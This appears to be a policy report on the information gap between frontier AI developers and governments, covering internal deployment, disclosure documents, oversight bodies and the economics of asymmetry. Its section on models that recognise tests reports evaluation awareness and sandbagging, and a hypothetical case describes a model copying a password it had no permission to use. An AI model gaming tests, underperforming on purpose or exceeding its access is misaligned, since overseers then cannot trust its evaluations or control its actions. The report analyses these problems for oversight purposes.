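# Information asymmetry between AI developers and governments

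## Developers, their models and the public bodies that watch them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models can write software, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision and answer expert questions in biology and chemistry. Governments want to know how much harm such models could do, whether because people misuse them or because the models act in ways nobody intended. The companies hold most of the evidence. A government sees what the developer publishes or has to report, plus whatever its own testers find if the developer gives them access. This gap is usually called information asymmetry.

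### From training run to release

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, code and images, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that material well. A second round of training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

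Training a model leaves the developer with a long record of the data and computing power used, saved intermediate versions of the model, and notes on failed experiments. Normally only research and engineering staff see this record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts even the knowledge that a new training run is under way as sensitive business information, so at this stage outsiders may not know that the model exists. Developers now also use earlier models for part of the work. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, so the record of one model can include the logs of another.

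Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Some measure ordinary skills. RE-Bench sets research tasks in machine learning and compares the model with human experts, while SWE-Bench Pro sets long software jobs. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. For these, evaluators often want a version of the model without the usual refusals, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task.

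A score from such a test means little without the details of the test. The result depends on which tools the evaluators gave the model, how many attempts it had and how much computing power it could use, and Charnock and colleagues note that the more complex tests are hard to run reliably. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct even though the agent made a serious mistake on the way, and only someone who reads every step will notice. The evaluation team keeps those step-by-step transcripts, along with the test settings and the abandoned runs. The public usually gets a selection of scores when the model is released. Government testers sometimes get the model itself before then,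 under voluntary agreements, and according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers frequently give the American testing centre versions with reduced safeguards or none.

By this point, the company is often already using the model itself. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used its Mythos model late in its development. This practice, called internal deployment, can give a model much more freedom than any customer would. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes systems that can read a company's private code, write to its experimental code and start training runs. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which the developer builds to comply with any request.

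The records here are session logs, alerts from monitoring software, lists of who may use the model and rules about what they may not use it for. Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer detailed questions, such as how long the model runs without a human steering it (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how much of the computing power the company spends on running models goes to the ones it uses internally. Only developers are in a position to keep these figures, and it is not certain that every developer keeps all of them.

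Engineers and the security and safety teams see these records. Outsiders usually see nothing, and they also lack the indirect evidence that a released product produces. Kwon and Casper point out that once customers have a system, users report problems, researchers analyze it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. None of this happens when a system is used only internally. An internal system also has no release schedule, so the company can keep retraining it and connecting it to other tools, and a test result from March may describe a version that is no longer in use by May.

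Safeguard testing checks how well a developer's safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or guarding the weights against theft. Staff and hired specialists, known as red-teamers, attack these measures and record what worked. The company has good reason to limit these records, which also include the filters' error rates, to a small group, because an attack that still works is dangerous in itself. But Anthropic and OpenAI have let American and British government testers attack non-public versions of their filters. When a model works inside the company, the developer also needs to know whether it can evade the software that monitors it and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

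Finally, management weighs the results and decides whether to release the model. Most frontier models reach customers through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Some companies publish the weights instead, and then anyone can run or alter the model and the developer can't take it back. Either way, outsiders can then test the model themselves, but they still don't see the usage logs, most of the abuse reports or the internal memos behind the release decision. Some models are never released, or go only to a few selected customers.

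These stages overlap in practice. Companies evaluate intermediate versions of a model while training continues, and they may use a model internally for weeks before they finish testing its safeguards.

### What counts as internal deployment

Researchers don't agree on what internal deployment is. Kwon and Casper define it as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization". They distinguish it from development, when the company has built the system but doesn't yet rely on it for any work.

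Charnock and colleagues object to the word "exclusively" and define internal deployment by what the model is used for. They consider a model internally deployed when the company uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning those that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The tasks they list are AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, model evaluations, safety research and maintaining core systems.

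A coding model might start writing a company's training code in January and go on sale in March. Its work inside the company is the same in April as it was in February, but the exclusive definition, read literally, stops covering it on the day of the sale, just when its internal role may be growing. Charnock and colleagues argue that the sale is irrelevant for most purposes, and that the model should be judged by its autonomy inside the company and the controls around it. This seems right, and Kwon and Casper probably wouldn't disagree. Their first example is Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, configured to access a company's private code. They may use "system" to mean the model together with its special access, in which case the internal version is still exclusive even though the model isn't.

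But the privileged-task test also has a gap. Kwon and Casper worry about a company that runs a highly capable model on detailed user data to keep users engaged for longer. This high-stakes internal use does not clearly match anything on the list of privileged tasks.

From here on, "internal deployment" means the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. This definition keeps Kwon and Casper's wider range of work but drops their condition of exclusivity. A model that nobody outside the company can use is an "unreleased model", the term Charnock and colleagues prefer. Outsiders can hardly judge how capable the most advanced unreleased models are, or what a thief could do with them.

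### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers condense some of this material into public documents. Three kinds matter most, and it is easy to mix them up.

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer names the capabilities it treats as dangerous and states what it will do when a model reaches them, such as tightening security or adding filters. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Writing the framework in advance is meant to settle the rules before the developer has a finished model and could make money by releasing it. It also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, although the company can rewrite it. Frameworks can cover models that are not for sale. OpenAI's applies to any internal agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier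 of capability.

A developer writes a system card for a particular model and normally publishes it when the model is released. The card describes the tests the developer ran, the scores, the problems it found and the safeguards it added. Google calls its version a model card. Most of what the public knows about a new model's dangerous capabilities on release day comes from this document, and the developer chooses which tests to include.

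In a risk report, the developer also judges how much danger its models pose with the safeguards in place, which takes argument as well as measurement. A risk report can cover several models and can be published without waiting for a release. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and a separate one on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its risk reports will also cover internally deployed models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models.

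If a framework commits the company to extra protection once a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the system card would give the results of a test with beginners, and the risk report would explain why the company considers the remaining danger acceptable or unacceptable. Charnock and colleagues cite a real example, Anthropic's two documents on Claude Mythos Preview. They cite the system card for detailed benchmark results and a significant leap in cyber capability, and the risk report for the model's wide internal use and a mean fourfold gain in productivity among the staff who worked with it. The risk report is therefore the better starting point for someone who wants to know how the model affects Anthropic's own research.

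### The public bodies

Only one of the five public bodies that matter most here, the EU AI Office, can itself force a developer to hand anything over. The office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act lets the Commission, acting through the office, demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and fine a company that refuses.

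Under a California law, SB 53, AI developers must file reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. The reports include quarterly summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so the office mainly receives reports rather than inspecting developers.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before release, but it has no legal right to access models and depends on what developers agree to share.

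Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The centre dates from 2023. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows its new official name, which followed President Trump's September 2026 instruction to federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This report uses the older name, CAISI, for both periods. CAISI evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, and cannot compel developers to take part.

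CAISI's position is weak in other ways too. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the centre had carried out more than 40 assessments, with all five major American developers taking part, but still lacked permanent legal standing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's according to the Associated Press, which also reported in November that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing is slightly too strong, since the centre asked for comments on draft guidance on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and NIST's list of releases has an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. The White House does not appear likely to give CAISI new powers. Its fact sheet on a June 2026 executive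 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), stresses that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of AI models.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that it adopted a charter on 15 October. The adoption started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology.

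The Super Intelligence Force has no known power to compel developers. Trump did not specify its authority when he announced it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that new laws and rules were not discussed at its first official meeting. The Force plans a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar trouble. Its leaders have told companies that they won't tolerate late notification, without naming a penalty. One leader, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can issue subpoenas, but that power belongs to the commission, not the Force.

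So far the Force has worked by agreement. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside review. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with administration officials to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

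## What an information asymmetry is and what it is not

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another party lacks. The term comes from economics, where the usual example is a used car. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) describes somebody who buys a new car knowing only the odds that it is a bad one, a "lemon". Driving it for a while gives the owner a much better idea of whether it is, but anyone who then wants to buy the car still knows only the odds.

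An information asymmetry can prevent trade even when everybody would gain from it. In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If the price is 1, owners keep any car worth more than 1 to them, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5. Buyers can't tell these cars apart and value the average one at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. Cutting the price doesn't help, because owners then withdraw the best of the remaining cars. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

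Akerlof also considers traders who all have the same estimate of each car's quality, even if the estimate is poor. The average car is then worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer. Because neither side knows more than the other, they can agree on a price in between, and cars still sell.

Like a car's owner facing a buyer, a frontier developer knows more about its product than outsiders do. It has trained the model, tested it and often used it for weeks before anyone outside sees it. But a government wants to know whether the model endangers people, including people who never deal with the developer, rather than what price would be fair. If the developer and the government know equally little about a dangerous model, they may both allow its release, even though two traders who know equally little about a car can still strike a reasonable bargain.

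### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) distinguishes two problems that arise when one person (the agent) makes a choice that affects another (the principal).

In a case of hidden knowledge, the agent has observed something that the principal hasn't. The principal may see exactly what the agent does and still not know whether it was the right choice. Arrow's example is a factory in a centrally planned economy, whose managers know how much it could produce but have a reason not to tell the planners, who would then demand more. Similarly, an AI developer's tests might show that its model can guide a beginner through most of the steps of making a pathogen. If the developer adds a filter and releases the model, the government can see the release and the filter, but without the test results it can't tell whether the filter is good enough. Anderljung,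 Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, note that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and expect AI developers to face similar incentives.

In a case of hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does and can't work it out from the result, because the result also depends on luck. Arrow mentions patients, who can't check how diligent their doctor has been. An AI example is a developer that lets an unreleased model rewrite its training code overnight without human review. If nothing goes wrong, outsiders see just what they would have seen if an engineer had checked every line.

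A developer can be called an agent even though no government hired it. Arrow uses the term for a driver who hits another car, though he admits this is an odd use of language, and for a polluter, with society as the principal. The polluter is probably the closest match for a frontier developer.

The distinction between hidden information and hidden action affects what a disclosure rule must require. A developer can pass on a test result in one report, but a report is weaker evidence of conduct, because the developer writes it afterwards and can change its practice the next day. To learn about hidden action, a government needs records the developer made at the time, or somebody in a position to watch.

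Governments also know things that developers don't. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "asset gain" for the capability a model gains when someone combines it with special assets that its developer and testers never had. These could include undisclosed software vulnerabilities or classified data on enhanced pathogens. A developer can't test for this, so an agency with such data might be the only party able to find out how dangerous the combination is. Few organisations hold such assets, and the secrecy around these assets makes the size of the effect very hard to estimate.

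### What people confuse with it

Shared ignorance means that neither the developer nor anyone else knows the fact in question. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries. If a government had ordered those companies to say whether their models would help a novice, they could only have answered honestly that they didn't know. They could usefully have disclosed their doubts and the tests behind them, but no legal duty could have produced the answer.

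Information that is public but unread is a separate case. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 runs to 244 pages, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). An official who hasn't read it is missing many facts, but can learn them with time and perhaps a good summary, without new legal powers. "Lacks" in the definition should therefore mean that a party can't get the fact without the cooperation of whoever has it.

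A government may also hold information that it can't interpret. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) finds that regulators and legislators often lack AI literacy, and that a few powerful companies dominate their picture of the research. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that it is hard to infer a level of risk from a benchmark result, because research on how AI could cause harm is at an early stage and benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

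When an agency can't make sense of a developer's score on a hacking test, the remedy depends on the reason. If the developer's own staff could explain what the score implies, the agency needs better experts. If they couldn't, the agency and the developer are equally ignorant, and somebody has to do more research. The agency might also be missing the test settings. This is the only one of the three problems that is an information asymmetry, and the developer can fix it by sending the settings.

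### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line. They sort the challenges of managing AI risk into four categories:

| Category | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Gaps in scientific understanding | Training objectives capture only part of what developers intend; nobody can reliably explain a model's outputs; tests before release don't reliably predict behaviour in real use |
| Information asymmetries | Developers often don't disclose their training data; high costs and unequal access keep outsiders from replicating or scrutinising their work |
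| Market failures | Competition rewards speed over safety; it is unclear whether existing liability law suits AI |
| Institutional design and coordination | AI develops faster than laws do; many sectors depend on a few models; harms and rules cross borders |

Information asymmetries would remain even if scientists closed all the gaps in their understanding of AI. Disclosure would not close those gaps either, because a developer that published everything it knew would still be unable to explain why its model produces a particular output. People who campaign for disclosure could stress this more.

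The line between information asymmetries and other gaps isn't always clear. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. Independent researchers can't afford to replicate such models, and Bengio and colleagues count this as an information asymmetry. But a university that can't afford a training run mainly lacks money, and it would still lack money if the developer answered all its questions. Bengio and colleagues also include opaque test methods that rely on undisclosed data in their discussion of scientific gaps, though developers could disclose much of this information now.

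Scientific gaps and information asymmetries together create what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may impose ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks. Early rules can also become outdated. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but developers can now also make a model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers, which the threshold doesn't count.

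Officials face a version of this dilemma with harms that have already begun. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) says that fraud, blackmail and some misuse in cyberattacks are clearly occurring, but that there is still little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Public bodies should neither dismiss the harms because the data is incomplete nor claim more certainty than they have. Media reports can give early warning, although they partly reflect what journalists find interesting.

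Disclosure can ease the dilemma only where the evidence already exists. A government waiting for proof that a model is dangerous might be waiting for research that nobody has done or for evidence that a company already has, and it cannot tell which from the outside. Even a company's disclosure that it doesn't know whether the model is dangerous is therefore useful, because the government then knows that waiting for the company is pointless.

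### Three parties and several gaps

The public is a third party, alongside the developer and the government. A confidential report to an agency closes the gap between the developer and the government, but the public learns nothing from it. The report also creates a gap between citizens and their own government, which now holds facts they can't use to judge its performance.

A developer can disclose the same fact publicly or only to regulators. Charnock and colleagues designed their proposed disclosures on internal deployment for both public documents, such as system cards, and non-public reports to regulators, such as those required under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. For example, the share of a model's code changes that a human reviews could appear in a system card that anyone can download or in a report that a few officials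 read.

Different people also need the information for different purposes. Anderljung and colleagues expect users to choose better systems and put pressure on developers, civil society to do research and campaign for policies, and policymakers to write better laws. A confidential report directly helps only the policymakers, and may do little for someone suing a developer over harm from a model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and people who seek evidence from them, including the model itself, the data, internal documents and usage logs. The list also includes computing power and software tools, without which a claimant who won access to a model might be unable to analyse it.

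Closing every gap isn't necessarily the aim, since some facts, such as a working attack on a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish.

### Logs, skipped tests and silent teams

The definition is easy to apply when one person knows something and another doesn't. Companies are messier.

Suppose a model working inside a company copied a password it had no permission to use. The monitoring software recorded this, but nobody has read the record. Under the definition used here, this is shared ignorance because no person knows about the incident. However, only the developer could find out, and it could do so in an afternoon. A duty to report known incidents would not reveal this one, and might even give the company a reason not to look. A duty to keep logs and search them for certain events could reveal it, as could a right for inspectors to search the logs. Rules could also require the developer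 to state what share of its logs anyone reviews. None of these measures would help if the software hadn't recorded the event.

Another developer suspects that its model could help with chemical weapons and decides not to test for it. Neither the developer nor the government knows whether the model can, so this is again shared ignorance, but the decision not to test is a hidden action. Anderljung and colleagues warn that developers may have incentives to "put blinders on". *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that companies have economic reasons not to investigate thoroughly problems that could hurt their products' sales or invite regulation.

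Under some voluntary commitments, a developer that does not assess its model has nothing to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the developer aims to inform governments "if we assess" that a model has reached a dangerous capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk. A legal duty to report test results would likewise not cover tests that were never run. A duty to list the dangers the company considered, the tests it ran and its reasons for skipping others would reveal a missing test, but not whether the model has the capability. To find that out, a government would have to require the test or run its own. The list would also omit any danger that nobody had thought of.

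In the third case, a safety team finds that a filter fails in one language, but the team's warning never reaches the executives who approve the release. Whether the developer "knows" depends on who counts as the developer. Arrow notes that hidden knowledge also arises inside firms when they decentralise, so the executives are in a position rather like the government's. It seems best to count whatever staff have learned in their work as the company's knowledge. Otherwise, managers could reduce what the company officially knows by not asking. A duty that covers only what an executive has signed off would miss the finding. A duty on the whole company, with a requirement to pass such findings upwards, is more likely to work, but it still fails if the team keeps quiet or a middle manager withholds the warning. *The Closing Window* recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, which would give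 staff a way to report the finding without going through management.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Anderljung and colleagues use this example to show how a company can game a fixed test. Volkswagen had hidden knowledge, because it had designed the cars that way. A language model can also behave differently under test without anyone having designed it to, and in that case the developer may be as unaware of the difference as the regulator.

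Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and models are often good at it. The Decoder cites a study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 on this ability in tasks where it acted as an agent. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result may reveal little about how it behaves with customers. Bengio and colleagues also cite experiments in which models underperformed on evaluations. This behaviour, known as sandbagging, could hide a dangerous capability.

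Testers have already run into this problem. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Apollo could not rule out that the low deception rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic then considered its best-aligned model, were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Apollo went further with Claude Opus 4.6, judging that it could gain little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026).

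Developers can intervene inside a model, which most outsiders can't do. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Opus 4.6 that represent being tested, then repeated its checks. According to the results quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, the model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results hardly changed. This suggests that the model may assist with misuse more often in real use than the tests indicate. But Anthropic also suggested, more innocently, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. In that case, it would do the same with real customers. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

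Later models have not made things clearer. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's two measures conflicted. thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model voiced such suspicions more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. It may well be, but a company that has to choose between its own conflicting measures is not withholding a known fact from anyone.

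Measuring evaluation awareness is hard for everyone. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that a ranking of models by awareness can depend on which model produced the examples of real use that researchers compare with the tests. They also found that a question that reveals awareness well in one model can do little better than chance in another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness the researchers measured.

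A disclosure duty could still make developers report how often a model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, what happened when they suppressed the signal, which measures disagreed, and whether an outside tester declined to draw a conclusion. But developers may not know how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, so a duty could not make them report that. Some of the best evidence on it comes from ordinary use after release, and as Strauss and colleagues point out, only the companies have the interaction logs.

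## What developers know about their models' capabilities

A developer knows a great deal about what its model can do, though it may be unsure how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. After release, outsiders can learn some of what the developer knows, but until then they mostly depend on what it chooses to tell them.

### Where the advantage comes from

Developers start learning what their models can do before outsiders can. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before public release. By release day, staff may have given the model thousands of real tasks, while most outside researchers have not yet used it.

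Developers have versions of their models without refusal training. Government testers sometimes get one, but university researchers normally have to work with the customer version, whose refusals hide what the model could otherwise do.

Developers can also afford far more computing power for testing than academic groups can. A hard test may need thousands of attempts, or one attempt that runs for days. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, asked AI companies in November 2026 to give academics access to their strongest models and enough computing time to test them. He was right to ask for both, because a researcher who has access to a model but can afford only a few attempts is running a much weaker test than the developer did.

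Developers leave some of their tests unpublished. They have good reason to, since a public test's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect only memorization. But outsiders can't run an unpublished test or judge whether it was hard.

Records of how staff use the model may be the most informative evidence. A test covers only the tasks its designers thought to include, whereas staff give the model whatever they are working on, and the logs show where it succeeded, where it got stuck and how much help it needed. Anthropic's estimate that staff became about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview could not have come from a benchmark, because it concerns people at work.

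### Why a score is a lower bound

A capability score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. Success on a problem shows that the model can solve it, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators gave it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts.

The number of attempts alone makes a large difference to a model's measured success rate. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, the chance is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. A developer that allows fifty attempts and an outsider who allows one could correctly report success rates of 92% and 5% for the same model.

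The chance that a model succeeds at least once in fifty attempts is the relevant figure when the user can easily tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. Somebody with fifty different recipes for a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory, so the chance of success on a single attempt is more relevant.

A model's failures at a task are weaker evidence that it can't do the task than they look. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail twenty attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so an evaluator who stops after twenty failures hasn't shown that the ability is absent.

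Developers can underestimate their own models for the same reason. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showed that the model could find and exploit programmers' mistakes in almost every piece of software it tried, including encryption software. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model could also find flaws in the mathematics behind encryption. For almost four months, customers had used a model with a significant ability that its published evaluations did not describe.

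A score can also be too high if the model has seen the answers or the marking software accepts wrong ones. In those cases, the score isn't a lower bound on the model's capability. An outsider needs the test settings, the number of attempts and some of the transcripts to tell whether a score is likely to be too high or too low.

### How long the lead lasts

A developer's lead over outsiders can be measured as the number of days between the first known use or test of a model inside the company and when outsiders get the model or its results.

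| Model | Earliest known date | What outsiders got, and when | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, an early version goes to staff | 7 April 2026, announcement and access for selected organisations | 42 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026, claim about the Navier–Stokes equations | 6 October 2026, 722 manuscripts but not the model | Still open on 6 October |
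| Claude research model | 16 November 2026, draft papers go to the US government and cryptographers | 30 November 2026, four papers but not the model | 14 days for the papers, still open for the model |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the February date. A few outsiders had access before the announcement. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, evaluated an early version in March. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public in April, so the public's wait was longer than 42 days.

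OpenAI's mathematics model is the clearest case of a company publishing a model's results without releasing the model. After a claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

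Mathematicians can check these results, but finished papers show little about how good the model is. A model that wrote 722 correct papers in 1,000 attempts would be far better at mathematics than one that needed 100,000. Readers would need to know the number of attempts, how much computing power each paper took, and how much the staff helped. OpenAI has these records, and nobody else can reconstruct them from the papers.

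OpenAI had been in a similar position a year earlier. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers noted that this model was still months from release. Anyone who judged OpenAI's abilities in mathematics by GPT-5 that month would have underestimated them.

Governments sometimes learn about a model's capabilities before the public does, but outsiders can rarely tell how much earlier. The 16 November date in the table is unusually exact, but it refers to draft papers rather than the model that wrote them. OpenAI has confirmed that it gave the American government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before release. By May 2026, CAISI had evaluated unreleased models from the leading developers without naming the models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea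 inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Without knowing which model CAISI tested, or when, an outsider can't tell whether officials had two days or two months to react.

AI Frontiers expected the lead to grow, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has a reason not to sell it to competitors. The argument is plausible, but these intervals are too few to confirm it, and they come from cases that the companies chose to disclose. The length of an interval also doesn't show how much better the internal model is. A two-month lead may mean a slightly more accurate chatbot or an ability that no public model has.

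A long lead can help defenders. AI Frontiers calls the time before release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything similar. But this only works if the developer tells those firms about the model or gives them access to it.

### AI that does AI research

Outsiders particularly want to know how much of developers' own research has been handed over to AI, since this affects how quickly the next models will arrive. Almost all the available figures come from the developers.

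Anthropic has published at least two measures of how much of its development work Claude does. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, a post on measuring the pace of AI development introduced an index of who does the company's AI research and development. The index put the share of work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work.

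The two figures differ so much because they measure different things. If a person designs an experiment and a model writes nearly all the code, the person is still leading. The index is closer to what a government would want to know, but it depends on judgements about each piece of work, which Anthropic's own models made.

A model that rates its own contribution might overrate it. If the same model applied the same standard to both months, this would distort the level more than the trend, and overrating alone could not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. If a newer model did the later ratings, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. Having people rate a random sample of the same work would show how large the error is.

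Measures of Claude's share of work also depend on whether they count tasks or hours. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead 74 that take eight hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours. An index that counts tasks can also rise simply because staff split their projects into smaller tasks.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition,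 which allows for human direction, but it makes the milestone less impressive than the name suggests.

No outsider can reproduce any of these figures. Doing so would require the list of research tasks, the logs of who did what, the rating instructions and the internal models, most of which would be very useful to a competitor. Researchers can test a released model on a public set of research problems such as RE-Bench, but that measures what the model can do, not what share of a particular company's work it does. No one can compare the two companies either, since one reports a share of work and the other a type of task.

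The figures are still useful. Anthropic disclosed that its ratings came from its own models, though it had no obvious need to, and OpenAI disclosed human interventions that made its announcement less impressive. But a company can change its measure or stop publishing it whenever the results become unfavorable, which is one reason some people want the law to require such reports.

### Why internal use leaves so few traces

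Kwon and Casper point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors scrutinize a released product. If the developer overstates how reliable the model is, thousands of people could notice within days.

When only a developer's staff use a model, the people who see its mistakes usually have to keep them confidential. For example, Google trained an internal coding assistant, "Gemini for Google", on its own proprietary data. Outsiders couldn't buy it, and testing the public Gemini would not have shown how good the internal one was, because the public version lacked that training.

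Outsiders sometimes learn about developers' internal models, but often by accident. In July 2025, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, according to AI Frontiers. The public could not have learned from xAI's products that the company had so many.

Other evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, such as OpenAI's manuscripts. These can be accurate and still give a skewed picture, because a company has much more reason to announce that an internal model has solved a famous problem than that it has failed at an easy one or has an alarming capability.

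Outside evaluations before release help, but they usually come late. AI Frontiers called for CAISI to test models earlier in development, because a model can be writing code and running experiments before the customer version is finished. The law also covers this period only partly.

### What AI companies found out about cryptography

In late 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects online communication. Anthropic published one set of findings. Only the existence of a second discovery is public.

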